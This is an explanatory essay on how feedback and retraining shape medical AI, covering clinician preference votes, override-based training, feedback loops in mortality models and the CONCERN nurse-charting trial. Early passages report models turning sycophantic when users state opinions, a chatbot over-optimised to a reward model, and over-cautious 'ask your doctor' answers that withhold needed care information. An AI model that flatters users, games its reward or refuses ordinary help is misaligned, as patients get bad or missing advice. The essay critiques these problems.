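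*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work in which stating the user's opinion reliably triggered sycophancy, while a claim to expertise made almost no difference. If this carries over to medicine, writing "I think I can stop these tablets" may be enough to shift the answer, and claiming to be a pharmacist would make little difference. The paper also cites a mathematical analysis of how training against a reward learned from ratings can amplify biases in those ratings.

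### Whether clinicians are better raters

Approval could instead come from people who can recognise bad advice, such as clinicians. On the online platform MOOVE, clinicians see two answers to a medical question, without knowing which models wrote them, and pick the better one. They also score the answers on scales from −2 to +2, where a negative score means the content is unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 18,685 comparisons by 736 clinicians across 13 models and found that models clinicians often preferred could still give unsafe answers at substantial rates.

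*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) is a fuller analysis of 26,804 comparisons. The table lists some of its models in order of clinicians' preference.

| Model | Preference score | Ratings that failed on harmlessness | Ratings that failed on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
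| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The most preferred model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures of all. Across the 12 models that the paper lists, the correlation between preference score and harmlessness failures works out at about −0.06, so preference says almost nothing about safety. (The paper prints −0.61 beside its chart of preference and failures, which its own table doesn't reproduce.)

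But the models didn't answer the same questions. Some had to interpret images of ECGs, while others were given only text. Of all answers about ECG images, 89.9% failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 3.6% in reproductive health. GPT-4o's poor accuracy may therefore be due in large part to the proportion of ECGs among its questions, and the table can't show which model is safest.

A better test is whether individual clinicians preferred the answer they themselves rated as safer. Elhassan and colleagues could check this in about 5,160 comparisons. The preferred answer had the better harmlessness score in 54% of them, the same score in 42% and a worse score in 4%. So when clinicians gave the two answers different harmlessness scores, they preferred the safer one about 93% of the time. The equivalent figure for accuracy is about 97%. Elhassan and colleagues stress that 46% of the votes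 carried no positive safety signal, which is true, but their phrase "poor proxy" seems too harsh for votes on a single pair of answers.

The more serious weakness is that the clinician has to pick a winner even when the two answers tie. This is harmless if both answers are safe, but if both are dangerous, the log records a win for a dangerous answer, and a model trained only on these votes would learn to write more like it. Extra votes would not reveal that both answers were bad, but a single negative score would.

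Presentation may influence clinicians too. Winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones. In a statistical model of the votes, length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the preferences than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit). But completeness isn't purely a matter of presentation, because an incomplete answer can be unsafe if it leaves out a warning sign.

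Elhassan and colleagues suggest reversing a vote when the clinician gave the losing answer a better score for harmlessness or accuracy. They report that this changes the models' ranking. The reversal would affect at most about 6% of the votes in the comparisons they could check, and it would not address pairs in which both answers are dangerous. The paper also recommends reporting how often each model's answers fail, which addresses those pairs directly.

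MOOVE tested finished models, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained on its votes. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fail less often.

### Feedback in use in 2026

Developers of at least some products now treat users' approval with more care. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot, built between January 2024 and April 2025. The chatbot's developers used models that predict thumbs-up ratings only to rank sample answers, because they judged these models unsuitable as a direct reward. They trained the chatbot with reward models built from annotators' preferences. They also watched for superficial habits, such as using emoji, that could raise a reward without improving the conversation.

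The twelfth version shows why the developers were cautious. A reward model trained on user conversations rated this version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet users engaged 2.9% less deeply with it. The developers concluded that they had trained the chatbot too hard to score well on the reward model, and from then on tried to keep each new version's win rate below 65%.

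This guards against a chatbot that scores well with the reward model but not with users. A chatbot that users enjoy but that gives them bad advice could still do well on the final measure, which was how many people used the chatbot and how much. Automatic filters and human testers did check each version for safety violations. The developers also cut the share of answers with a "preachy" tone by 30.9%, which is sensible for social chat, but a warning about mixing two drugs can also sound preachy.

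Work on medical assistants tends to replace approval with a safety test. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* retrained four models over several cycles on signals of medical safety. It reports improvements of up to 42% in measures of how well the models detected harmful requests, with trade-offs in how often they wrongly refused. The benchmark, CARES-18K, tests resistance to adversarial prompts, so the gain may not carry over to conversations with worried patients who want agreement. *MedOmni-45°* comes closer to that problem by putting misleading hints into 1,804 medical questions and measuring whether a model follows the hint or the facts. The correct answers come from medicine rather than users' ratings, so they provide outside information that a log of approval lacks.

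Training a model to resist users can also go too far. Gringras, a physician at Harvard's school of public health, argues that the main safety benchmarks count harm from what a model says but not from what it leaves out. A chatbot that answered every question about antidepressants with "ask your doctor" would look safe on such a test, even if the patient asking had run out of tablets and needed to know about withdrawal that night. His test, IatroBench, has 60 clinical scenarios and scores each answer separately for harm from what it says and harm from what it omits.

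## Retraining on clinicians' responses to the system

Clinicians who use decision software also rate it, in effect, whenever they follow or reject its advice. Unlike the raters on MOOVE, they are treating real patients, and a hospital can later see how those patients did. A developer might retrain a model on these responses, or on the outcomes recorded since the hospital began using the software, but the software has already influenced both.

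Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study, according to a review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Developers usually take this as a sign of bad alerts or tired clinicians, but Singh and colleagues want to use overrides as training data, much as chatbot developers use ratings. They work for Altitude, a company in this business, and developed their framework during a live deployment. They say validation is still under way, so the paper offers an argument and a design but no test results.

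### What an override could teach a model

The paper's main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. One clinician checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, and accepts. A second knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started a patient on it without help, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third accepts because she accepts 95% of what the software recommends. Counting responses gives two for the drug and one against, but only the first clinician's response is much evidence about the drug.

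Singh and colleagues therefore weight responses by capability. If the software recommends r and the clinician does a′ instead, the probability of that choice is

P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)]), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

R is the value of an action for a patient in state s under payment contract c, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. κ is the clinician's capability in that area of medicine, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are positive constants. If the alternative is better by one unit, a clinician with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time and a clinician with β = 2 chooses it 88% of the time. Training also gives more weight to responses from clinicians with a higher β.

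Even a capable clinician's override can have several causes, so the framework sorts overrides into five types.

| Type | Why the clinician overrode the advice | What the developer should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knew something the system didn't, such as that the patient wasn't taking their tablets | The information about patients |
| Judgement | Had the same information and disagreed | The value of the action, R |
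| Workflow | Agreed, but had no time during the visit | Nothing (discard the override) |
| Protocol | Had to follow a clinic rule | The information about the organisation |
| Capability | Lacked the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The estimate of κ, and perhaps the support offered |

This is a sensible list, and it would stop a developer from treating a shortage of time as a medical opinion. But nobody observes the types, so Singh and colleagues propose to infer them from what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides, what other clinicians did, and any reason given. Their classifier would output a probability for each type.

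Even the paper's example of a judgement override is debatable. In it, an experienced doctor rejects the SGLT2 inhibitor because the patient's potassium is 5.6, which is high. These drugs don't generally raise potassium, so another doctor might call the rejection a mistake.

### Suppression bias

If many clinicians reject a treatment because they find it difficult, a model trained on their overrides may stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. In their example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject an SGLT2 inhibitor because they are unsure how to manage it.

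Suppose 15 of 50 clinicians accept a treatment and 35 reject it. The log-odds of acceptance, which are positive if most clinicians accept and negative if most reject, are ln(15/35), or −0.85. If only 12 of the 50 are able to judge the treatment, and 10 of those accept it, the log-odds among those 12 are ln(10/2), or +1.61. The same set of responses can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which clinicians are counted.

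Giving the able clinicians more weight doesn't necessarily fix this. The table counts each response in proportion to its weight.

| Weight of an able clinician, relative to the others | Weighted acceptances | Weighted rejections | Log-odds of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 35 | −0.85 |
| 1.67 | 21.7 | 36.3 | −0.52 |
| 3.5 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 55 | 43 | +0.25 |
| Only the 12 count | 10 | 2 | +1.61 |

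The second row uses the paper's formula with β₀ and β₁ both set to 1, a capability of 1 for the able clinicians, and 0.2 for the others (the paper's figure for low capability). The model still learns to reject the treatment. The paper's notation does not make clear whether the weight also acts inside the preference formula during training. If it does, a relative weight of about 1.9 is enough to reverse the result, but 1.67 is not. Singh and colleagues' claim that the framework is robust to suppression bias "by construction" is too strong, because the result depends on these settings. They also propose reducing the weight of overrides classified as capability problems, but that requires the classifier to be right.

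The formula also treats lack of skill as random error. Since β is always positive, the formula implies that even the least capable clinician will choose the better action more than half the time. In the example, only 5 of the other 38 clinicians (13%) accept the treatment. If the treatment is right, no value of κ can produce that figure. Their lack of confidence makes them more likely to reject it, and a realistic model would need a separate term for the treatment's difficulty.

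Adding the term would make the model more realistic but harder to learn from the log. The 38 clinicians' log-odds could be −1.89 because the treatment is bad, or because it is as good as the able clinicians think but difficulty lowers the log-odds by 3.50. This is the same problem as separating need from access in a record of care received.

### Finding the 12 clinicians

Someone still has to identify the 12 clinicians who can judge the treatment. Singh and colleagues would do this by alternating between two steps. The program first holds the values R fixed and rates clinicians as capable if R predicts their behaviour well. It then holds those ratings fixed and updates R, giving more weight to the clinicians it rated as capable.

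This can go wrong from the start. If all clinicians begin with equal weight, the program learns that rejection is better and rates the 35 who rejected the treatment as capable. Suppose it gives them a capability of 0.9 and the 15 who accepted 0.2. With β₀ and β₁ at 1, the log-odds of acceptance fall from −0.85 to −1.31, which moves the program further towards the wrong answer. It may also rate a clinician who accepts almost everything as highly capable, because her behaviour is easy to predict.

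In practice a program would have records of many decisions by each clinician. If most of the other recommendations were easy to judge, it might identify the able clinicians from their responses to those. But this assumes that clinicians who judge the easy recommendations well also judge the difficult one well.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this circular process could settle on values that reflect clinicians' shared bias instead of patients' benefit. They would base their initial estimates of clinicians' capability on credentials, experience and specialist training, and later test the finished model against patients' outcomes. If the actions it rates highly are associated with worse outcomes, they would reject the model and start again with stronger assumptions about which clinicians are capable.

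Credentials have the advantage of coming from outside the log, but an experienced doctor may have trained before the drug existed. Outcomes are better evidence in principle, but clinicians may refer the sickest patients to cardiologists, so comparing outcomes would be subject to the same hidden confounding as the sepsis policies. The paper says causal methods are necessary here and leaves them to others.

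A developer could also test clinicians on cases with known answers. In the heart-failure example, randomised trials show that most of the 35 are wrong, so the developer doesn't need overrides to learn that the drug works. Overrides would be more useful for finding exceptions, such as patients who can't tolerate the drug, and for identifying which clinicians need help to prescribe it. The second use seems to deserve more attention, because offering a dosing checklist does little harm if the classifier has wrongly labelled a clinician as nervous.

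### Advice that disappears

Singh and colleagues name four more ways the system could fail, and say their design doesn't automatically prevent any of them. Capable clinicians may share a bias, which the weighting then amplifies. Clinicians who accept everything may look as if they agree. Patients may change insurers or get care elsewhere, so the outcomes needed to check the model are missing. Most seriously, a model can't learn from responses to advice it no longer gives.

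In the paper's example, an organisation has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override the model's referral advice, and the model, retrained on their responses, gives that advice less often and eventually stops. Some patients who needed a cardiologist get worse, and the log records their decline without linking it to the missing advice.

Meanwhile, the usual measures improve. For example, a system might give 100 recommendations a week, 40 of them for referral, and clinicians might override 25 of the referrals and 5 of the rest, a rate of 30%. Once the system stops recommending referrals, clinicians override 5 of 60, and the rate falls to about 8%. A manager would probably conclude that the model had improved.

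This resembles the selective labels problem, except that the model determines which cases get labels. The paper recommends comparing the model with guidelines, tracking advice it has stopped giving, and occasionally testing suppressed advice on cases set aside for this. These checks would help, but testing may be slow. If the system showed clinicians 5% of the suppressed referrals, they would see two a week. If 24% of the responses came from clinicians able to judge the referrals, collecting 12 such responses would take about 25 weeks.

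### Whether payment has to reward outcomes

Singh and colleagues also claim that a model can learn values aligned with patients' long-term health only where clinicians are paid for outcomes. Under fee-for-service, an organisation earns money from each visit or procedure, so referring a patient to a cardiologist brings in revenue. They favour tying payment to health targets, and their preferred example is ACCESS, a Medicare model that pays if a patient reaches a target, such as a blood pressure or blood sugar threshold, within a year.

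The paper is right that payment affects what clinicians do, and a model trained on their behaviour may learn its effects. But this doesn't show that outcome-based payment is necessary. A researcher could collect patients' outcomes under any payment system, and a trial could establish that a drug works even if every doctor in it earned a fee per visit. Paying clinicians a salary, as some organisations do, also removes the reward for extra visits. The paper doesn't compare models trained under different contracts.

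Such a comparison would be difficult. Singh and colleagues say that a clinician will almost certainly treat two similar patients the same way, whatever their insurance. They think payment affects treatment more slowly, through the staff, training and procedures that an organisation builds up. Organisations with different contracts would therefore also have clinicians with different skills, and a single organisation's log wouldn't be enough to separate the effects of the contracts from those of the skills.

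Outcome-based payment is not enough either, because an outcome target is still a proxy for patient benefit, though a better one than the number of visits. If the target is an HbA1c below 8%, an organisation gets paid for moving a patient from 8.3% to 7.9% but not for moving another from 12% to 9%, although the second patient may benefit more. A model trained on the behaviour this encourages could learn to favour patients near the threshold.

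The framework also makes the payment contract part of an action's value. Singh and colleagues say they deliberately departed from earlier work here, because they think the right action depends on economic as well as clinical value. A hospital that wanted to avoid clinically harmful priorities would have reason to keep the two values separate, so that a doctor could see when a recommendation ranked highly mainly because it paid well.

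### Clicks without reasons

Most of what clinicians do on a computer is harder to interpret than an override, which responds to specific advice. Electronic record systems keep audit logs of who opened which part of a patient's chart and when. Hospitals keep these logs mainly to detect improper access, but the logs could also help show whether a prediction affected care.

Even working time is hard to infer from an audit log. If a doctor's entries for one patient are at 10:00, 10:04 and 10:20, an analyst who treats any gap over five minutes as a break will count four minutes of work. With a cut-off of 30 minutes, the analyst will count 20. The doctor may have spent the longer gap reading the chart, examining the patient or answering the phone.

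Inferring why a doctor acted is harder still. In the Swiss intensive care pilot, lactate tests were more common after BEACON's alarms than at similar times without one. Even if the alarms caused the whole difference, a developer couldn't tell from the log which tests they had prompted, and would need to know that to label individual responses correctly.

A log can also be ambiguous about why a clinician didn't follow advice. Singh and colleagues note that *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, the study of intensive-care clinicians using the AI Clinician, found four patterns: clinicians ignored the advice, relied on it, considered it, or negotiated with it by adopting part of it. If the log records only acceptance or rejection, ignoring advice looks the same as considering it carefully and deciding against it.

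Asking clinicians for their reasons is the obvious remedy, but it takes time. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 patients would handle 400 to 600 recommendations a week. At ten seconds each, giving reasons would take 67 to 100 minutes a week. They therefore suggest responses of one or two clicks, and treat the stated reasons as noisy. They don't report their classifier's accuracy or show that training it jointly with the other two models would converge. For now, asking about a sample of decisions seems more reliable than inferring the reasons for all of them.

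### Outcomes that the model has changed

A developer can ignore overrides and retrain on patient outcomes instead. Retraining is the usual remedy for changes that come from outside a model, such as an ageing population, and this is a good reason to do it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes these changes from those that the model's own use causes.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a simulation on real records in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024 without retraining. With weekly retraining, it fell only from 0.851 to 0.838, and monthly retraining did about as well. The model predicted hospital admission, which is itself a decision by clinicians, so the simulation shows how well retraining kept up with practice but not whether the right children were admitted.

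Changes that the model causes are a different matter. Fybish and Susnjak describe a measure called performative risk,

PR(θ) = E over D(θ) of the model's error,

where θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once people use it. An ordinary test uses data from before deployment, while this one uses data that the model helped to produce. It is more realistic, but it isn't a measure of benefit to patients, since a model can reduce its error by making its own forecasts come true.

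Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated retraining a model that predicts which patients will die. They used the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died. In the simulation, doctors who trust the model give palliative care to the patients it predicts will die. If they do this for a patient who would otherwise have survived, the patient dies, and the next version of the model is trained on that death.

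The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model predicts will die. It started at 20%. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die anyway and 900 would survive, so the first model wrongly predicts that 180 of the survivors will die. If doctors always follow it, the new records will contain 280 deaths instead of 100.

The researchers reset the model's threshold after each update to keep the false positive rate at 20%. But they calculated the rate from records that included the wrong deaths, as a hospital would have to. Suppose the updated model flags all patients like those 180, as well as 20% of the 720 recorded survivors. Its false positive rate is 20% according to the records, but it flags 324 of the 900 patients who would have survived, or 36%.

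In the simulation, the false positive rate grew with each update when doctors fully trusted the model. In one test with logistic regression, AUROC stayed stable as this rate grew, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. In another test, a random forest that was never updated did worse than one updated each year with correct outcomes, but better than one updated with outcomes the model had changed.

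Retraining only on the latest year of data was among the worst options, although other research had found it best after a hospital changed its record system. Keeping the original training data slowed the damage, and so did doctors following the model less often. Adam and colleagues also tried leaving patients out of the new data. Leaving out everyone the model had flagged worked best, but on these records it improved AUROC even without a feedback loop, so the result may not carry over to other hospitals.

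Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, which is fair. Staff would notice if a hospital's death rate nearly tripled. Doctors would also see many of the wrongly flagged patients improve before anyone stopped treating them.

### When successful alerts spoil the data

An alert that works creates the opposite error, because the next model is trained on a patient who looked very ill but did well. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from the same Boston hospital and the Mount Sinai system in New York.

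For their first test, they divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model on one, simulated its use in the next, and retrained it at the end of each. They set the model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. Even when alerts prevented only 5% of the deaths they correctly predicted, one retraining reduced AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27.

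ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the ranges from the published version of the study:

| Simulated use | Loss |
|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Using both models at once | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy |

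These are relative losses, so the fall from 0.44 to 0.27 counts as 39%. The second row matters even to hospitals that have never retrained a model, because a model that prevents kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, which changes the data for any later mortality model. In the preprint, 404 of 1,074 deaths were linked to kidney injury. When alerts prevented 5% of the injuries they correctly predicted, only 18 deaths changed in the training data, but specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

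The losses from retraining are surprisingly large even when alerts prevent few deaths, and they grow slowly as alerts prevent more. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when alerts prevented 5% of predicted deaths, and to 0.41 when they prevented 50%. This may be partly because Vaid and colleagues also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients with low scores, so they changed the outcome for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk.

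If 1,000 of 10,000 patients would die, a model that catches 900 of them and prevents 5% of those deaths saves 45 people. With a specificity of 0.44, it correctly clears 3,960 survivors, but neglect then kills 1% of them, or about 40. The new records therefore contain nearly as many unexpected deaths as unexpected survivals. Those deaths could badly degrade the retrained model, because to catch 90% of all deaths it must lower its threshold to include patients who look healthy.

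Vaid and colleagues tried adding a feature that recorded whether doctors had acted on a prediction, and separately tried excluding patients whose doctors had done so. Neither repair fully restored specificity after retraining. Both require a record of which predictions doctors acted on, and Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid urging health systems to start keeping one.

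### Evidence from a deployed system

Few approved medical AI products are reported to have been retrained after deployment, so most of the evidence still comes from simulations. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) based the simulation in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* on CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented harm.

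Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The researchers then simulated retraining under a range of conditions. In the one closest to CHARTwatch, they assumed that an alert would save 10% of the patients who would otherwise have had a bad outcome. AUROC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses added up. If each retraining lowered AUROC by 0.01, ten would reduce it from 0.80 to 0.70.

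This is much less alarming than the fall Vaid and colleagues found after one retraining, and the assumption about how often alerts help has some basis in practice. But the finding comes from a conference poster about one hospital, and the researchers simulated the retraining instead of deploying a retrained model. They don't list neglect of low-scoring patients among the conditions they varied, which might account for some of the difference.

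Colacci and colleagues also tried removing every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, since the alert might have saved them. They report that this may help, but it also removes many correct records. If 33 of 100 patients with alerts would have deteriorated without them and the alerts save 3, then 30 deteriorate and 70 don't. Removing all 70 removes the 3 misleading records, but also 67 correct records of false alarms. Every remaining patient with an alert has a bad outcome, so a model trained on these records could badly overestimate the risk for similar patients, even if it still ranked them well by risk.

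A hospital may also retrain a model that has nothing wrong with it, because successful treatment can lower its AUROC, as in the earlier example of the clinic with a new heart drug. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found the same effect in simulations based on a published model.

They propose correcting the performance figures for the effect of the alerts. For the share of alerts that are correct, the correction is

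corrected share = observed share − CE/P(A),

where P(A) is the proportion of patients who get an alert, and CE is the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model causes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients get an alert, 24 of them have a bad outcome, and the alerts have prevented another 16. CE is −0.016, so the corrected share is 0.24 + 0.016/0.1, or 40%. The model is right about 40 of the 100 patients, although the log shows only 24.

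The correction worked well in simulations, but it depends on knowing how many bad outcomes the treatment prevents. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that estimating this from records requires the untestable assumption of no hidden confounding. They also assume that the model affects care only through its alerts, so the correction doesn't account for the neglect of low-scoring patients that Vaid and colleagues simulated. The method handles only one prediction per patient or visit, so it can't yet correct the figures for a sepsis alert that updates its score every 15 minutes.

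## Nurses' charting as a warning sign

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. Its developers designed it to use nurses' suspicions, whereas the first Epic Sepsis Model picked up doctors' suspicions as a side effect. In a large randomised trial, the death rate was about a third lower on units where staff could see CONCERN's scores. This trial is the best evidence so far that a model can learn from clinicians' behaviour and help patients.

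### What CONCERN counts

A nurse may notice that a patient looks pale or slightly confused before any measurement becomes abnormal. Worried nurses check more often and write more, but other staff rarely read what they write. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records have nothing as noticeable.

*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses how often nurses record vital signs but ignores the readings. It counts 15 kinds of entry over the previous 12 hours, including blood pressure checks, comments attached to a reading, notes, as-needed drugs given and scheduled drugs withheld. It counts entries made at common and uncommon times separately, so a check at 3 am is counted apart from one on the morning round.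 Another 21 inputs come from the content of nurses' notes, such as mentions of chest pain or general concern, and four more give the time.

The number of comments nurses write about a patient's oxygen level can be more informative than the reading itself. A nurse may keep the reading normal by repeatedly increasing the patient's oxygen supply, even as the patient gets worse. Nurses told the researchers that they use comments to point this out to doctors.

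The model's target was whichever of five events happened first: death in hospital, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or a call to the rapid response team, which treats deteriorating patients on the wards. The last two are decisions by staff. A nurse who checks a patient more often may also call the team, so some of the model's accuracy comes from predicting what worried staff will do next. Accuracy on this target would therefore be weak evidence that the model helps patients.

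The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), describes a coloured icon that staff see next to each name in the patient list. The icon is green for low risk, yellow for increased risk and red for high risk. The developers set the thresholds so that 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow. On a 30-bed unit, that usually means one red patient at most and six or seven yellow ones. Staff can click the icon to see which factors raised the score and how it has changed over 72 hours. Patients have no score until they have been in acute care for 12 hours.

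### The claim of 42 hours' extra warning

Accounts of CONCERN often say that it detects deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than scores based on vital signs. The figure comes from a comparison of likelihood ratios,

L(x, h) = P(score x | event h hours later) / P(score x | no event h hours later).

A red CONCERN score 48 hours before an event was about as informative as a high score on either of two standard vital-sign scales 6 hours before one. This 42-hour difference doesn't mean that CONCERN flagged the same patients that much sooner.

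A likelihood ratio also doesn't show what share of deteriorating patients a score flags. Suppose one score flags 10% of the patients who will deteriorate and 2% of the others, while a second flags 40% and 10%. The first has the higher ratio (5 against 4), but the second flags four times as many of the patients who will deteriorate. The comparison is good evidence that nurses' charting adds information to vital signs, but much weaker evidence that it gives two days' extra warning.

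The approach has since worked on other data. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists a 2025 study that reproduced it with records from 208 American hospitals. The page calls the study independent, although two leaders of the CONCERN project were among its authors.

### Passing a nurse's worry to a doctor

CONCERN also reflects a clinician's suspicion, and Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk. It differs from a sepsis alert in who receives the information. A doctor who has just ordered a blood culture learns little from a sepsis alert that the order helped to trigger. But when a nurse has checked a patient four times since midnight, the next nurse on shift and a doctor covering several units may not know.

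This also limits CONCERN. Like BEACON, the Swiss intensive-care model, it will probably give a low score to a patient nobody is worried about, however ill the patient is.

### The randomised trial

The CONCERN team published its trial in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The trial ran at four hospitals in New York and Massachusetts from July 2020 to October 2022, according to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah. The protocol planned for 86 units, but the trial included 74, according to UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. The researchers randomly assigned whole units rather than individual patients, because staff care for many patients and could have carried what they learned from one group to the other. On the control units, the software calculated scores but didn't display them.

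Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) reports 33,024 hospital stays in the CONCERN group and 27,869 in the usual-care group. The table combines that article's results with the confidence intervals from Liu's *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*. A ratio below 1 means less of the outcome with CONCERN.

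| Outcome | Adjusted ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.78 |
| Length of stay | 0.91 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Sepsis | 0.93 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 1.25 | 1.09 to 1.43 |

Some of the published figures don't agree. Liu gives the sepsis ratio as 0.96, but 0.93 fits the interval better. Most accounts say stays were 11.2% shorter, while a ratio of 0.91 implies 9%. In Casey's *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (2025), one of the trial's authors says 12% more people left the hospital alive. The share of patients who survived could have risen by 12% only if at least 10.7% were dying under usual care, which is implausibly high for a trial made up largely of general wards. The 12% may instead describe how quickly patients went home alive.

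The result for deaths matters most. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the CONCERN units simply had healthier patients, and how often nurses chart doesn't affect whether a death is counted. Even the cautious end of the interval, 0.78, would be a large benefit.

There are still reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. Randomising 74 units gives less protection against chance differences than randomising 60,893 stays would. Staff on the CONCERN units had about 30 minutes of training and knew they were using a new warning system, which may have made them more alert to deterioration. The researchers planned to revise the model between phases, so the result doesn't come from one fixed version. The trial excluded children, emergency departments, and cancer, maternity and psychiatric units. It counted only deaths in hospital, and the 2021 protocol did not list sepsis as an outcome.

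Other warning systems have rarely had such a clear effect. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found no clear effect on intensive-care transfers in six trials or on cardiac arrests in three. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol* reports that introducing a digital system for vital signs made no significant difference to deaths, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. CONCERN may work better because it uses different information. But when one trial finds a much larger effect than similar studies, the true effect is often smaller, so a second trial would be valuable.

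### More transfers to intensive care

The 25% rise in unplanned transfers could mean that doctors moved patients in time to save them, or that they moved some who didn't need to go. Columbia's licensing page, *Clinical decision support system using artificial intelligence*, incorrectly says that the trial reduced these transfers. Liu, who is enthusiastic about the system, advises hospitals to add intensive-care capacity before adopting it.

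Lee, Cato and colleagues, in *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, looked at 1,013 stays in which a patient had an unplanned transfer. Patients from CONCERN units died less often and had shorter stays than those from usual-care units. The researchers take this as a sign of timely treatment, but the same result could occur if the extra patients transferred were less ill. Suppose 100 patients would normally have been transferred and 30 of them would have died. If the alerts add 25 milder cases, of whom 3 die, mortality among transferred patients falls from 30% to 26% without anyone being saved. The comparison of all patients on the randomised units avoids this problem, so it is much better evidence.

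Because unplanned transfers are part of the target, the rise also makes some red scores self-fulfilling, which complicates later checks of the model's accuracy.

### Who benefited, and where hospitals have used it since

A model based on nurses' attention could easily have favoured the patients who already got the most attention. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Lee, Cato and colleagues, 2025) checked for this in the trial. Clinicians opened the detailed screen about equally often for patients of different sex, race, ethnicity and language. The reduction in deaths was similar in most groups, and larger among patients whose first language wasn't English (a ratio of 0.42, against 0.64 overall). Perhaps the signal helps these patients more because it doesn't depend on them describing their symptoms in English. This is one subgroup among several,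 so the result needs confirming.

Columbia University describes a study at a rural hospital in which the scores agreed with experts' chart reviews for 97% of 265 patients. The experts read the same charts, so they would also tend to miss deterioration that nobody recorded. A study of CONCERN's use in five health systems is under way, but it is observational, so it can't confirm the effect on deaths the way another randomised trial could.

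### Comparison with the Epic Deterioration Index

The Epic Deterioration Index, a more conventional system, also has encouraging results. It calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. RWJBarnabas Health, which runs 11 hospitals in New Jersey, set it to alert the rapid response team when a patient reached the highest-risk threshold. Becker's Hospital Review reports that mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% in an evaluation of 23,132 high-risk patients, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026.

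This study compared patients before and after the rollout, so its evidence is weaker than CONCERN's. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so part of the improvement came from differences between the earlier and later patients. Other unmeasured differences, such as changes in staffing or treatment over the same period, could explain more of it.

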